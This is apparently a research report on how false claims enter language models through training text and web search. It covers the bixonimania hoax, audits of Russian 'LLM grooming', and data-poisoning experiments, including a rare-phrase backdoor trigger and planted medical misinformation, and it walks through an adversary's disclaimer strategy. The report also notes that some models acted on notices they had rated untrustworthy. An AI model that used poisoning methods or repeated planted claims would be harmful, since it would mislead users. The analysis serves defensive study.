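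Small models can benefit too if the software around them is good. *ClaimCheck* (2025) describes a fact-checking system that searches the live web and uses Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion weights. The system correctly judged 76.4% of the claims in a standard test. Without evidence, Qwen3-4B alone correctly judged 52.0% and the much larger GPT-4o 53.2%, so having evidence made far more difference than model size.

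Yang and colleagues also report large gains from search. GPT-4o corrected 53% of its earlier mistakes, and Moonshot-V1, a Chinese model, corrected 60%. But to save money, they gave the models web access only for claims the models had already got wrong. Search therefore couldn't lower the score, and the test can't show how often it would have led a model to change a right answer to a wrong one.

Giving a model the right page is not always enough. *Evaluating open-source Large Language Models for automated fact-checking* tested whether models could tell if a fact-checking article was about a given claim. Llama 3 70B did this well, with an F1 of around 0.9, but Mixtral 8x7B averaged 0.65, not far above chance. A model that cannot match an article to a claim may apply the wrong verdict or ignore the right one, which would also help explain why the smallest Llama gained so little from PolitiFact's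 summaries.

A model may also recognise a falsehood and act on it anyway. *Beyond Belief* (2026) gave models with software tools false notices in simulated tasks, and some models acted on notices they had explicitly rated as untrustworthy. Warning them beforehand only partly protected them. Nearly all the fact-checking studies test models by asking for a rating, which would miss this kind of failure.

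In the PolitiFact test, OpenAI's search models mostly cited sources that NewsGuard rates as highly reliable, but the audiences of the cited sources leaned left, even when the researchers excluded PolitiFact itself. The researchers could not tell whether this was due to the models, the search engine or the mix of reliable sources available. Users who distrust those outlets may not accept a correction that relies on them, even if it is accurate.

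A model with a good search tool is much more likely to judge a well-known, already fact-checked claim correctly than one relying on its training. Training still matters for claims that no one has checked yet, because the model has to judge them from what it already knows and whatever other evidence it can find. The claim that Barron Trump was running for Senate suggests that, for some of these unchecked claims, ordinary accurate pages can help a model as much as a fact-check would.

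## Can adversaries use disclaimers and debunks to reach models?

An adversary who wants chatbots to repeat a false claim has to get it into their training text or their search results. Corrections should make this harder, but they could also help the adversary. A disclaimer may lead people to leave up a false page they would otherwise take down, and a debunk repeats the wording of a falsehood on reputable websites. Nobody seems to have shown that either tactic has changed what a model learned in training, and the real cases mostly involve chatbots that can search the web.

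### The argument for a disclaimer attack

In the laboratory, notices barely reduced what models learned from plausible false documents. An adversary might therefore publish a falsehood with a disclaimer, satisfy the people who check the page, and count on models to learn the claim anyway. This argument has three premises:

1. A disclaimer makes a false page acceptable to readers, hosts or moderators who would otherwise object to it.
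2. Crawlers collect the page, and the programs that prepare training text keep it.
3. A model trained on the page takes up the claim without the disclaimer.

Nobody appears to have tested whether a disclaimer helps a false page get past moderators. It plausibly could, since many platforms make exceptions for satire, parody and fiction. People who own a website need no permission to publish on it, so they would gain little in this way by admitting that a page is false. A disclaimer would be most useful on a moderated site that looks reliable, such as a server for scientific papers.

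The premise about collection has better support. Common quality filters don't check for truth, so a disclaimer in the middle of an article is unlikely to get the article removed. If the disclaimer is in a banner, text extraction may delete it, and the training text would then contain the false claim without the disclaimer that human visitors see.

The evidence that models behave as this argument requires comes from fine-tuning experiments. It is fairly strong for plausible claims and weak for absurd ones, and it may not apply to pretraining.

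Even if all three premises hold, an adversary gains from disclaimers only if they keep enough extra pages online to make up for weakening each page's effect on a model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a host keeps 30% of false pages without disclaimers and 90% of those with them. Suppose also that a disclaimer reduces what a model learns from a page by 10% if the claim is plausible and by 80% if it is absurd. For a plausible claim, posting 100 pages with disclaimers would then have the same effect on a model as 81 surviving pages without them, compared with 30 if the adversary had left the disclaimers off. For an absurd claim, adding disclaimers would reduce the effect from 30 pages' worth to 18. So if the attack works at all, it is mainly a danger for plausible claims, which moderators are also least likely to notice.

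### An invented eye disease

The closest real case is an experiment by Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden. She invented bixonimania, a condition that supposedly discolours the eyelids of people exposed to blue light from screens. In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, she says she wanted to show her students, most of them in medicine or psychology, how text on the web ends up in a chatbot's answers. Her team consulted physicians and patients to keep the hoax as harmless as possible.

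The name was a clue, because doctors use the ending "-mania" for psychiatric conditions. The team first used it in March 2024, in two posts on the blogging site Medium. Two papers followed on Preprints.org, a server for research that has not been peer reviewed.

The server received the first paper, *Using Machine Learning to Detect Bixonimania* (2024), on 15 April and posted it on 26 April. It describes software that identifies the disease from photographs of eyelids with 92% accuracy. The results section calls this an impressive feat "as this entire paper is made up". The paper also mentions fictional participants and the disease's "fictional nature". The lead author's name translates roughly as "lying loser". The funders include a foundation named after Sideshow Bob, a villain from *The Simpsons*, and the acknowledgements thank a professor at Starfleet Academy for use of a laboratory aboard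 the USS Enterprise.

The second paper, *Bixonimania* (2024), went online on 6 May. It presents a randomised trial in which four weeks of blue light darkened the skin around the eyes of "fifty made-up individuals". It also reports a stronger effect in people with skin types Q and Z, although the scale dermatologists use runs only from I to VI.

Chatbots were already repeating the claim. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, which draws on a report in Nature, Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania an intriguing and relatively rare condition in April 2024. Google's Gemini attributed it to too much blue light, and ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms might fit it. Some of these answers were to questions that named bixonimania, and others were to questions about discoloured eyelids and blue light.

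The claim then appeared in a peer-reviewed journal, Cureus. In *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact*, Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra (2024) studied 250 patients at a hospital in India who had dark circles under their eyes. In their discussion of screen time, they described bixonimania as "an emerging form" of the condition linked to blue light, and said research on the mechanism was under way. Cureus published the paper in November 2024 and retracted it on 30 March 2026.

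Nature reported on the experiment on 7 April 2026. Three days later, the server withdrew the second preprint, 23 months after posting it. *Withdrawn* (Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep, 2024), the page that remains, has one sentence of explanation, which describes the content as fabricated and not valid research. A model trained on this sentence could learn that the study was fake, but the sentence does not state that the disease does not exist.

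### Where the disclaimers went

The first preprint contains at least half a dozen admissions that something in it is invented, but none are in the abstract, which presents bixonimania as a rare disorder that affects about one person in 90,000. The server also had a page for the paper, credited to Izgubljenovic, Tippet and colleagues (2024), that showed only the abstract and the publication details. A crawler that saved only this page would have collected the false claim without the admissions, so they would have been missing before any extractor or model processed the text.

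The abstract of the second preprint has the same defect, apart from the odd skin types. Indexes and search tools copy abstracts, so they spread much more widely than full papers. An admission deep in a paper may therefore do little to protect a model.

People also removed the disclaimers. Banchhor and colleagues reduced an openly labelled hoax to one confident sentence in a medical journal. Osmanovic Thunström thinks this made language models more likely to treat the disease as real, because a peer-reviewed paper now named it. She suspects that researchers increasingly rely on AI tools for their references without reading the sources. Whether or not that happened here, the journal paper was more dangerous as training text than the preprints, because it gave readers no reason to doubt the claim.

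The disclaimers did not stop the paper from getting through, but the case gives less support to the idea that disclaimers help a false page get accepted. The server approved the first preprint in ten days, with its admissions included. Osmanovic Thunström had put the jokes there because she thought a human would catch them, and she was surprised that no filter did. The most likely explanation is that nobody read the paper closely.

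### Training or web search?

Osmanovic Thunström presents the experiment as evidence that models learned the blog posts and preprints through training, and points to Common Crawl as the main source of the text behind commercial models. Training is unlikely to explain the earliest answers, because developers normally need months to collect text, train a model and release it. At the end of April 2024, the first preprint had been online for less than a week and the oldest blog post for about six weeks. A chatbot connected to a search engine could have found the pages the day the engine indexed them.

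Search would also have worked unusually well for this claim. Nobody else had used the word "bixonimania", so a search for it could return only the hoax. The team had created a data void by inventing a name.

Later answers are harder to interpret. Smithsonian magazine reports that ChatGPT might still have suggested the disease in 2025, by which time developers could have trained models on pages from 2024. Osmanovic Thunström describes a typical exchange in which the chatbot first proposed conjunctivitis, allergies and other real conditions. It suggested bixonimania only after the user had rejected these and mentioned long hours at a screen and an interest in blue-light glasses. This could happen if the model had weakly learned the preprints' content in training, or if it ran a web search for eyelids, screens and blue light.

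Testing models with web search switched off would show whether they learned of the disease in training or found it through search. A researcher could ask several open-weight models about the symptoms, some with knowledge cutoffs before March 2024 and some with later ones. If only the later models mentioned the disease, they must have learned of it in training. Neither Scientific American nor Smithsonian magazine describes such a test.

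After the Nature report, several chatbots began giving corrected answers. Bixonimania now has a Wikipedia page that identifies it as an invention, and news articles about the hoax probably outnumber the pages that presented it as real, so future models will mostly encounter the name together with its debunking. These corrections happened because Osmanovic Thunström revealed her hoax, which a real adversary would not have done.

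### Did Russia groom the chatbots?

The Pravda network, a much larger operation, doesn't use disclaimers. It is a collection of pro-Kremlin websites that has used AI tools to publish millions of pages of Russian propaganda. The sites attract few human readers, so researchers suspect they are aimed at software. They use the term "LLM grooming" for flooding the web with false claims so that language models will absorb or retrieve them.

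In March 2025 NewsGuard reported that leading chatbots had repeated the network's false claims in 33% of answers to relevant questions. The figure was widely quoted, but *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, an audit in Harvard's Misinformation Review, disputes it. The audit criticizes NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of questions or its scoring rules, for using obscure questions designed to get around the chatbots' safeguards, and for including in the 33% some answers that had flagged the claim as disinformation.

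The researchers used 13 questions for their own audit. Five came from NewsGuard, three concerned broad claims that reputable media had widely debunked, and five concerned narrow claims that appeared in Pravda stories and were mostly too obscure for anyone to have debunked. On 22 April 2025 they put each question to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2, four times from Manchester and four times from Bern, which gave 416 answers.

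Only 21 answers (5%) supported a false claim. Thirty-four answers (8%) cited Pravda sites, but only four of them did so to support the claim. Most of the rest called the claim unverified or connected it with known disinformation, but about a third presented it as one side of conflicting reports.

All 34 citations appeared in answers to narrow questions, 14 from NewsGuard's set and 20 from the researchers' own. Questions about broad, widely debunked claims produced none. The researchers conclude that data voids explain the citations better than grooming does, because they would expect groomed chatbots to cite the network's sites in answers to all kinds of questions.

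That inference is too strong. An adversary who floods a neglected subject with pages is using a data void, so both explanations can be true of the same answer. The researchers acknowledge that someone may create a void on purpose, as Osmanovic Thunström did. Their results do suggest that flooding works badly against claims that reputable sites have covered.

The averages also hide large differences between chatbots. Gemini gave 14 of the 21 answers that supported false claims, while nearly all the citations of Pravda sites came from Copilot. At least 17 of the supporting answers did not rely on a Pravda citation. Gemini may have found the same claims on other sites, learned them in training, or guessed. The researchers think guessing is unlikely, because different chatbots supported the same false claims and none of them invented web addresses. Gemini's answers to the same question also disagreed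 17% of the time on average, so an audit that asked each question once could have produced quite different figures.

Testing a chatbot that has web search cannot show what is in the model's weights, so both audits and the newer ones are limited evidence about training.

### Newer audits point to search

In October 2026, the Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* reported a far higher figure than the Harvard audit. The Index, which rates the disinformation risk of news sites, chose only subjects with little or no mainstream coverage. Claude Sonnet 5 repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in 70% of its 128 answers, and Mistral Large did so in 71%.

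The gap between 5% and 70% is probably due more to the questions than to any change in the chatbots. GDI asked only about data voids, whereas the Harvard audit included claims that the press had covered widely. GDI also counted contested claims, not just false ones. Neither number measures how often a chatbot will mislead an ordinary user, because few people ask about such subjects.

The language of the question also affects which sources assistants cite. Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies (2026), in *LLM grooming, measured*, analysed 18,263 answers that four AI search assistants gave to questions about Latvia's 2026 parliamentary election. The assistants cited sources that hostile states own or influence in 34.6% of Russian-language answers, 9.8% of English answers and 4.0% of Latvian answers. These figures measure exposure rather than error, because an assistant may cite a source to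 dispute it. The share of answers citing such sources did not rise as the election approached. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues attribute the differences between languages mainly to how the assistants retrieve pages.

Some operations seem to target chatbots' web searches directly. According to InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, the British think tank Demos examined 3,000 answers from five models about claims by the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a Russian body under EU sanctions. Only 52% of the answers refuted the claims outright, while about one in six supported or amplified them and another 31% used them without mentioning their source. Demos also described false stories planted on credible-looking websites so that chatbots searching the web would treat them as reliable.

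This tactic resembles the disclaimer attack more than the Pravda network does, because the adversary again relies on the credibility of a page that people or programs have little reason to reject. A chatbot can therefore avoid every known propaganda site and still repeat the propaganda.

### Propaganda in the training text

For *Pravda in the pipeline*, the Digital Forensic Research Lab of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, looked for propaganda in training data instead of in chatbots' answers. It searched Common Crawl, a web archive used to train AI models, for pages from known Russian and Chinese propaganda operations. The archive held 37 articles from the English-language Pravda site in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later.

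That growth is rapid, but it started from almost nothing. A single Common Crawl release contains about two billion pages, so even if one release contained all 40,000 articles, they would be one page in 50,000. This share is negligible on most subjects, but the articles could be most of the text about a particular Ukrainian laboratory claim that only Pravda has covered. DFRLab expects the effect to be stronger in languages other than English, where models have less text to learn from.

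DFRLab could not test whether a model had learned any of these articles. Its researchers looked for memorised text in the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, the pretrained model before Meta turned it into an assistant. They gave it the opening sentence of an article and compared its continuation with the original. But this model's knowledge cutoff is December 2023, before the network published most of its pages. DFRLab's prediction that the Pravda material will "almost certainly skew" future models is therefore untested, and developers may filter the pages out before training.

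The researchers could test older material, with mixed results:

| Material | What Common Crawl had saved | What Llama reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| An RT article on supposed US biological laboratories in Ukraine, January 2023 | At least 17 copies from 2023 | Nearly the whole article, almost word for word |
| "Reliable Russian News", a site of Russia's Doppelgänger operation | Nearly 10,000 pages from 2023 | Nothing |
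| Articles from Glassbridge, a network of Chinese PR firms | Pages with no article text | Nothing |
| Press releases that circulated on Glassbridge sites | Readable text | One release almost word for word, and some firms' contact details |

Common Crawl saved the Glassbridge propaganda network's pages without the article text, because a script adds that text after the page loads. The same limitation can lose fact-checkers' labels. It kept the propaganda out by accident, and it would not stop a crawler that runs scripts. The press releases were in ordinary HTML, so Common Crawl captured them.

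The RT result is good evidence that the article appeared more than once in Llama's training data. It doesn't show that Llama would repeat the claim when asked a plain question about laboratories, and DFRLab did not ask it such questions. A base model continues whatever text it is given, and the best continuation of an RT article is the rest of that article.

The failure to reproduce Doppelgänger's text is also hard to interpret. DFRLab concludes that the operation has made little progress with models, and Meta may have filtered the site out. But models mostly memorise wording they have seen many times, and 10,000 different pages might each have appeared only once. Varied text can teach a model a claim without the model memorising any one version of it. DFRLab's method could therefore miss training on varied text, which is the kind that best instils beliefs.

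Further training on true statements partly repaired Tian and Rizoiu's models after they had learned false claims about capital cities. DFRLab is therefore too pessimistic when it describes full retraining as the only remedy for false content in a model's weights.

### How many documents does it take?

Discussions of grooming often cite a study that Anthropic published in October 2025 with two British partners, the Alan Turing Institute and the government's AI Security Institute. DFRLab cites it as showing that 250 malicious documents can compromise the answers of even very large models. The result is important, but it does not concern false claims.

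The researchers trained models with 600 million to 13 billion weights on ordinary text mixed with a small number of poisoned documents, in which gibberish followed a rare phrase. The trained models produced gibberish when the phrase appeared in a prompt and otherwise behaved normally. About 250 poisoned documents were enough at every size, although the largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Many researchers had previously assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed share of the training data, which would make larger models harder to poison.

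Other training text can contradict a false claim about a familiar subject, but not a malfunction triggered by a rare phrase. Only the 250 documents contain that phrase, so nothing contradicts what the model learns about it from them, even if a trillion tokens of clean text are added. By contrast, if 250 pages contain the claim that hydroxychloroquine cures COVID-19 and 10,000 contain the claim that it does not, a model that copied these frequencies would give the false answer a probability of 250 / 10,250, or about 2.4%. Doubling the dataset without adding false pages would roughly halve that probability.

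The experiment also tested something easier than instilling a belief, because the malfunction has to appear only when the trigger does, and nonsense output is enough. A belief has to hold up in answers to people who have never seen the poisoned text, who ask in their own words and may push back.

An invented disease is somewhere between the two. At first only the hoaxers had written about bixonimania, so nothing contradicted the claim, just as nothing contradicts a trigger. A small, fixed number of pages might be enough to teach a large model that the disease exists. This is an inference from the poisoning result, and nobody seems to have tested it, but it suggests that thresholds of a few hundred documents are more relevant to data voids than to well-covered subjects.

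Alber and colleagues tested data poisoning on well-covered medical subjects in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025). They replaced part of The Pile with machine-written medical misinformation and trained models on the result. Replacing 0.001% of the training tokens was enough to make a model more likely to produce harmful medical errors. The poisoned models scored as well as clean ones on the usual medical benchmarks, so a developer who relied on those benchmarks would not have noticed the poisoning.

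The table sets these two studies beside three that came up earlier.

| Study | What the researchers planted | Amount that had an effect | Stage of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and partners | Gibberish after a rare phrase | About 250 documents | Pretraining |
| Alber and colleagues | Medical misinformation | 0.001% of tokens | Pretraining |
| Waight and colleagues | Text scripted or curated by the Chinese state | 6,400 documents | Additional pretraining |
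| Slocum and colleagues | One false claim | 2,000 to 10,000 documents | Fine-tuning |
| Tian and Rizoiu | A false story about bushfire arson | 100 short passages | Fine-tuning |

These amounts are not directly comparable. In the two fine-tuning studies, false text made up a much larger share of the training text than it would on the web. Alber and colleagues came closest to web conditions, because their false text was a tiny part of a large dataset that also contained plenty of sound medical information. But they measured a general tendency to make harmful errors, not belief in one chosen claim.

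None of the amounts in the table is for documents with disclaimers. Testing the full disclaimer attack would require adding a few false pages with disclaimers to a realistic pretraining dataset. The closest experiments either leave out the disclaimers or train on far more false text than the web would supply.

### Baiting fact-checkers

An adversary can also try to get other people to publish the claim. Operation Overload, a pro-Russian campaign that the research firm CheckFirst exposed in 2024, flooded newsrooms, fact-checkers and researchers with requests to verify fabricated material. The Harvard audit cites it as an example of how such campaigns exaggerate their influence to confuse researchers and justify their budgets.

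Provoking fact-checkers into debunking a video that few people have watched takes time they could spend on one that millions have. Language models may give adversaries another motive to provoke debunks, because a debunk describes the false claim on a reputable site, in clean prose that quality filters tend to keep.

Whether this helps the adversary depends on how much the claim had already spread. To use invented numbers again, suppose a fabricated story appears on ten obscure pages, and the bait persuades 40 organisations to debunk it. If each debunk states the claim once and the truth once, there are now 50 false statements and 40 true ones. This improves the training data for a model that would have learned the story from the ten pages, since 44% of the statements are now true instead of none. The calculation also assumes the worst case, in which the model treats a quotation in a fact-check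 as an endorsement.

The adversary could gain if ten pages were too few to teach a model the claim, because the debunks would then introduce a claim the model would otherwise never have learned. This would do harm only if the model learned the claim from a fact-check but not the denial. Unlike the documents in the notice experiments, though, a fact-check argues against the claim throughout. The riskiest debunks are probably those that repeat part of the falsehood in the headline.

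Links can also help propaganda reach models indirectly, because crawlers tend to visit a site more often when other sites link to it. DFRLab thinks Common Crawl began to save more Pravda pages in late 2024 because its crawler had started to rate the site as more valuable. Fact-checkers and researchers who link to a propaganda site as evidence may raise its rating, but it isn't clear how much, if at all, their links did so in this case.

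No one seems to have studied whether debunks that a campaign solicited have affected any model. The little evidence available suggests that debunks generally help, at least when a chatbot can search. In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, chatbots cited no Pravda sites when asked about the broad claims, which the press had widely debunked. Chatbots also corrected their answers about bixonimania after journalists exposed it. Neither comparison isolates the effect of a debunk, because well-known claims also attract ordinary reporting.

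Operation Overload would make a good test. Its operators sent out many fabricated stories, and fact-checkers debunked some and ignored others. If the two groups had spread about equally beforehand, a researcher could ask a model about both with web search switched off. If the model treated the debunked stories as true more often than the ignored ones, attracting debunks would have helped the campaign mislead it, while the opposite result would mean that the campaign's effort had backfired by protecting the model.

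## What could publishers, platforms and developers do instead?

Fact-checkers can link to a saved copy of the post they are debunking, which avoids sending crawlers to the original. Duke University's Reporters' Lab, which tracks fact-checking around the world, has offered them public links to such copies since late 2024. Most other remedies take more effort, and fact-checkers control few of them. Publishers control the wording of their pages, platforms control what appears beside a post, and developers control what a model trains on and what it looks up.

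| Remedy | Who must act | Closest evidence | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put the correction and the true account in the main text | Journals, news sites, fact-checkers | Accurate versions of bushfire posts misled models far less than the originals | Editors have to change pages they would rather leave alone |
| Publish the correction in machine-readable form | Journals, fact-checkers | An open index flagged nearly all of a sample of retracted papers | Small, but wasted if developers ignore it |
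| Filter out false or retracted pages | Developers | Tests on harmful text, not false claims | Models may get worse at recognising what they never see |
| Exclude false passages from the training loss | Developers | Tests on toxic text and invented authors | Someone has to find the false passages |
| Rewrite false pages | Developers | The same bushfire experiment | The training text no longer shows what people wrote |
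| Warn or train models to resist false notices | Developers | Simulated tasks with software tools | Models also turn down genuine requests |
| Check databases while answering | Developers | PolitiFact summaries greatly improved GPT-4o's ratings of claims | Covers only what someone has already checked |

### Corrections in the main text

Elsevier could state the retraction of the French hydroxychloroquine study in the abstract, for example by opening it with "The journal retracted this study in 2024, and readers should not rely on its finding about hydroxychloroquine". Copies of the abstract would then include the notice, and software that extracts text from web pages would be no more likely to remove it than the rest of the abstract.

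The abstract could also say that randomised trials found no benefit from the drug, which would give a model something to learn in place of the claim. Editors may resist this because a retraction is a decision about one paper, not about whether a drug works. But a notice can cite later trials without ruling on the drug itself, and human readers would find that useful too.

Fact-checkers can apply the same idea to headlines, for example with "Police charged 24 people with deliberately lighting fires". Nobody seems to have tested either piece of advice by training a model on corrected web pages, so the evidence for it comes from the bushfire experiment and the research into negation.

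Publishers can also replace the old copies they control. A journal can serve only the PDF marked as retracted at the paper's address and send that version to services that store its articles. Deleting the paper would be worse, because historians and investigators need to see what it claimed. COPE's guidelines call for retracted papers to stay in the archive for that reason, and a marked copy meets that need as well as an unmarked one.

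### ClaimReview after Google

Fact-checkers can also publish corrections as data. Many use ClaimReview, a tagging format that records the claim, who made it, when, and the fact-checker's rating. A developer could use these records to find pages that repeat a debunked claim. The tags are usually inside a script element, which text extractors discard, so they won't reach a model unless someone collects them separately.

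For ten years, the main reason to add the tags was that Google displayed the ratings in its search results. In June 2025, Google announced it would phase this out. According to Poynter (2025), a spokesperson called the change a minor cleanup that affected very few results and did not affect traffic to fact-checkers' pages. Full Fact, a British fact-checking organisation, complains in *The web just got a little harder to trust* that the plainer results now leave out the fact-checker's conclusion.

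The format is open, so other search engines and AI companies can still read it. Fact-checkers had tagged more than 250,000 articles by mid-2025, and Poynter reports that some were already using the tags to supply information to chatbots. Google's *Fact Check Tools API*, which was still documented in August 2026, lets software search the same fact-checks as Google's public Fact Check Explorer.

Retractions have a more reliable system than fact-checks. Crossref, the non-profit that registers DOIs for most journals, publishes machine-readable retraction records and took over Retraction Watch's database in 2023. Software can look up a paper's DOI without interpreting any prose, whereas it has to match a fact-check to a claim that people word in hundreds of ways.

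### Platforms are paying for fewer fact-checks

Both kinds of data depend on people to keep producing corrections. Meta ended its US fact-checking programme in 2025, and on 9 September 2026 it announced a test of Community Notes in 16 Spanish-speaking countries in Latin America, as a step towards replacing professional fact-checking there. It gave no date for the switch. The next day, Meta's Oversight Board, which the company funds to review its moderation decisions, objected that notes are not an adequate replacement and often rely on fact-checks themselves (The Straits Times, *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes*, 2026).

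Meta says in its defence that notes now label twice as many US posts on a typical day as its old fact-checking programme did. But the notes seem to be on different posts. Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*, looked at Instagram posts that the US bureau of the news agency AFP had fact-checked since April 2025 and found notes on only 3.0% of them, compared with 20.5% on X. Meta replied that its programme is young and needs time. Even if Meta is right about the volume, a developer who relied on its notes would miss nearly all the claims AFP considered worth checking.

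The loss of Meta's money matters beyond Meta's own sites, because the same payments supported fact-check articles on the open web. Organisations in Meta's fact-checking programme received on average about 45% of their 2024 revenue from the company, according to a survey by the International Fact-Checking Network (IFCN), which represents fact-checkers worldwide. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) reported that the Australian news agency AAP's contract with Meta would expire at the end of 2026 and that its fact-checking unit might not last much longer.

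The number of fact-checking projects has fallen only modestly so far. *2026 census* (Ryan, 2026), the Reporters' Lab's annual count, lists 437 active projects in June 2026, down from a peak of 464 in 2024. But more than 30 projects stopped in 2025 and only 10 started. The International Fact-Checking Network's *State of the Fact-Checkers Report 2025* (2026) draws on survey responses from 141 organisations in 71 countries. Three-quarters described themselves as financially vulnerable or in crisis, as Ryan reports, and more than a third had cut staff.

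### Free to read, or paid for?

AI companies benefit from fact-checkers' work and mostly don't pay for it. Fact-checkers gave their tags to Google for free, and AFP has complained that others sometimes use its fact-checks without its knowledge or consent. One response is to charge, as Maldita.es has done by selling and licensing its data. PolitiFact's *At GlobalFact 2026, fact-checkers report challenges* describes research by a speaker named Erdelyi on 20 organisations, only two or three of which survive on donations alone. Erdelyi suggested selling services to businesses, such as monitoring misinformation for insurers.

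That may keep fact-checkers in work, but crawlers won't find a report written for an insurer. News publishers face the same conflict, since around 60% of reputable sites now block at least one AI crawler. They have good reasons, including copyright and the cost of serving the traffic, and it would be odd to ask them to give up control of their archives to help companies that compete with them for readers.

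Publishers can open only part of their sites to crawlers. A robots.txt file can allow a crawler into one folder and exclude it from the rest, so a newspaper could open its corrections and fact-checks while still charging for its reporting. Journals could do the same with retraction notices, which COPE already wants them to make free to read. Publishers would lose little income, because few readers pay for corrections. Payment by developers makes most sense for organisations that publish only fact-checks, because opening those would give away their whole product.

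### Filtering false pages out

A developer who wants to remove falsehoods from training data can filter by source, by record or by content. Filtering by source takes the least work, because one decision covers a whole site, but it is also the least precise. The French study appeared in a journal from a major publisher, so blocking disreputable sites would not have removed it, and a blocked site may carry many accurate pages.

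People also dispute the ratings behind such lists, often along political lines. For English, a developer could fairly reply that developers already build similar judgements into their quality filters without publishing them, and that outsiders can at least argue with an open list. But outlets under government editorial control supply roughly a tenth of the Uyghur web text in one large dataset, and blocking them would remove a good deal of ordinary language along with the propaganda.

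Filtering out papers that are recorded as retracted avoids most of the argument about what to remove, since a journal has already made the decision. But it leaves in all the papers that cite the retracted work as sound. Developers should also remove only the copies that aren't marked as retracted, so that the training data still includes the retraction.

Content filtering has been studied the longest, though mostly for harmful text. In *Mitigating harm in language models with conditional-likelihood filtration* (2021), Ngo, Raterink and colleagues wrote phrases typical of harmful views and used a language model to calculate how likely each phrase was to follow each document. They then removed the documents that made the phrases likely. Models trained on the remaining documents produced less harmful text and scored slightly worse on standard benchmarks.

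The same method might backfire with a false claim. "Hydroxychloroquine cures COVID-19" is a likely continuation of an article promoting the drug, but perhaps also of a fact-check that has just quoted the claim twice. A filter built this way could remove rebuttals along with the articles promoting the claim, and it would have trouble with satire too.

Removing misinformation can also leave a model ignorant of it. A model that had never encountered the enthusiasm for hydroxychloroquine couldn't explain why people bought it, and might not recognise claims about the drug when a user repeated them. Developers can partly avoid this by removing pages that merely assert a falsehood and keeping rebuttals and histories that describe it. For toxic language, however, descriptions may not be enough. Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*,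 found that a model trained on almost no toxic text was the worst they tested at recognising toxic comments. Adding polite text from the same forums did not help.

Leading developers filter their training data but say little about how. Meta and Google say they removed material such as toxic text from the data for Llama 3 and Gemma, but Wang and colleagues note that neither has published its exact criteria. Toxicity is usually visible in the wording, so we cannot infer from a toxicity filter how the companies treat a fluent article with a false conclusion.

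### Leaving false passages out of the loss

Wang and colleagues propose keeping the risky text and changing what the model learns from it. The model still reads every token, but a program first flags the tokens that the model should not learn to write. Ordinary tokens contribute to the loss as usual, and flagged ones follow a different rule:

loss = −Σ log p(ordinary token) − Σ f(flagged token)

In the masked version, f is zero, so nothing rewards the model for predicting a flagged token. In the "unlikelihood" version, f is log(1 − p), which penalises the model for finding the token probable. If "cures" in a false article is flagged, the three rules compare as follows:

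| Rule for the token "cures" | Loss if the model gives it 10% | Loss if the model gives it 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 2.30 | 0.51 |
| Masked | 0 | 0 |
| Unlikelihood | 0.11 | 0.92 |

Ordinary training rewards the model for moving towards 60%. Masking removes the reward, and unlikelihood training reverses it.

To test this, the researchers continued training OLMo 1B, a small open model, on 4 billion tokens, about 5% of which came from Reddit documents that had failed a toxicity filter. Ordinary training made the model write much more toxic text. With either of the new rules, the model wrote less of it and became better at recognising toxic comments than it did with ordinary training. Unlikelihood training made the model somewhat worse at handling harmless Reddit text, probably because the penalty spread to anything that resembled the flagged sentences.

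Applying the method to false claims raises two difficulties. First, the passages to mask are harder to find, because a classifier needs factual knowledge to spot a false medical claim but not to spot an insult. Second, the model may still learn from the text left unmasked. In the researchers' second experiment, they fine-tuned the model on facts about invented authors and masked only the authors' names. The model then used an author's name in 4% of its answers, compared with 34% after ordinary training. But it still answered 21% of questions about the authors completely correctly, compared with 28% after ordinary training and 3.5% before any training.

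The model learned the substance from the words around the mask. That is a success for copyrighted names, but it suggests that masking a false claim may not stop a model from learning it. If a developer masked "hydroxychloroquine cures COVID-19" but left in "her patients recovered within days", the model would still be trained to predict a consequence of the claim, and might learn the claim from that. The developer would have to mask every passage in the article written as if the claim were true.

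Masking might work best where a correction follows the falsehood, though nobody appears to have tried this. If a developer masked a false post but not the Community Note below it, the model would read the post but be trained to predict only the note. The note's position below the post is probably a weakness in ordinary training, but it would be an advantage here.

Developers can also mask the label instead of the text, excluding it from the loss so that the model reads it but doesn't learn to write it. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) describes training a 120-billion-weight model on unsafe material marked with a special "quarantine" token. The model trained with that token masked behaved markedly more safely under an ordinary prompt than an otherwise identical model trained without masking, though the researchers don't know why. The experiment concerned unsafe behaviour,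 but it suggests that anyone who adds source labels or reliability tags to training text should test training with and without masking them.

### Rewriting instead of removing

A developer could also have a language model rewrite false pages before training. Of the treatments for false training text that have been tested directly on misinformation, this one had the best result, but that result comes from the bushfire experiment, which covered only one story and a few small models.

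The cost looks manageable if the developer rewrites selectively. Slocum and colleagues paid about $4 per million tokens for their synthetic documents. At that price, rewriting a dataset of ten trillion tokens would cost $40 million. If a developer instead started from the 250,000 fact-checks tagged with ClaimReview and found 100 pages repeating each claim, at 1,000 tokens per page, rewriting those 25 billion tokens would cost about $100,000. Finding the right pages would probably cost more than rewriting them.

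A careless rewrite makes it look as if nobody ever made the claim, which is also false. If the page quotes a politician's speech, the rewrite misquotes the politician. Attributing the claim instead of erasing it avoids this ("in July 2020 a group of doctors claimed that the drug was a cure, but trials found no benefit"). The model doing the rewriting also needs the fact-check in its prompt, or it may rewrite the page to match its own mistakes.

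### Teaching models to resist

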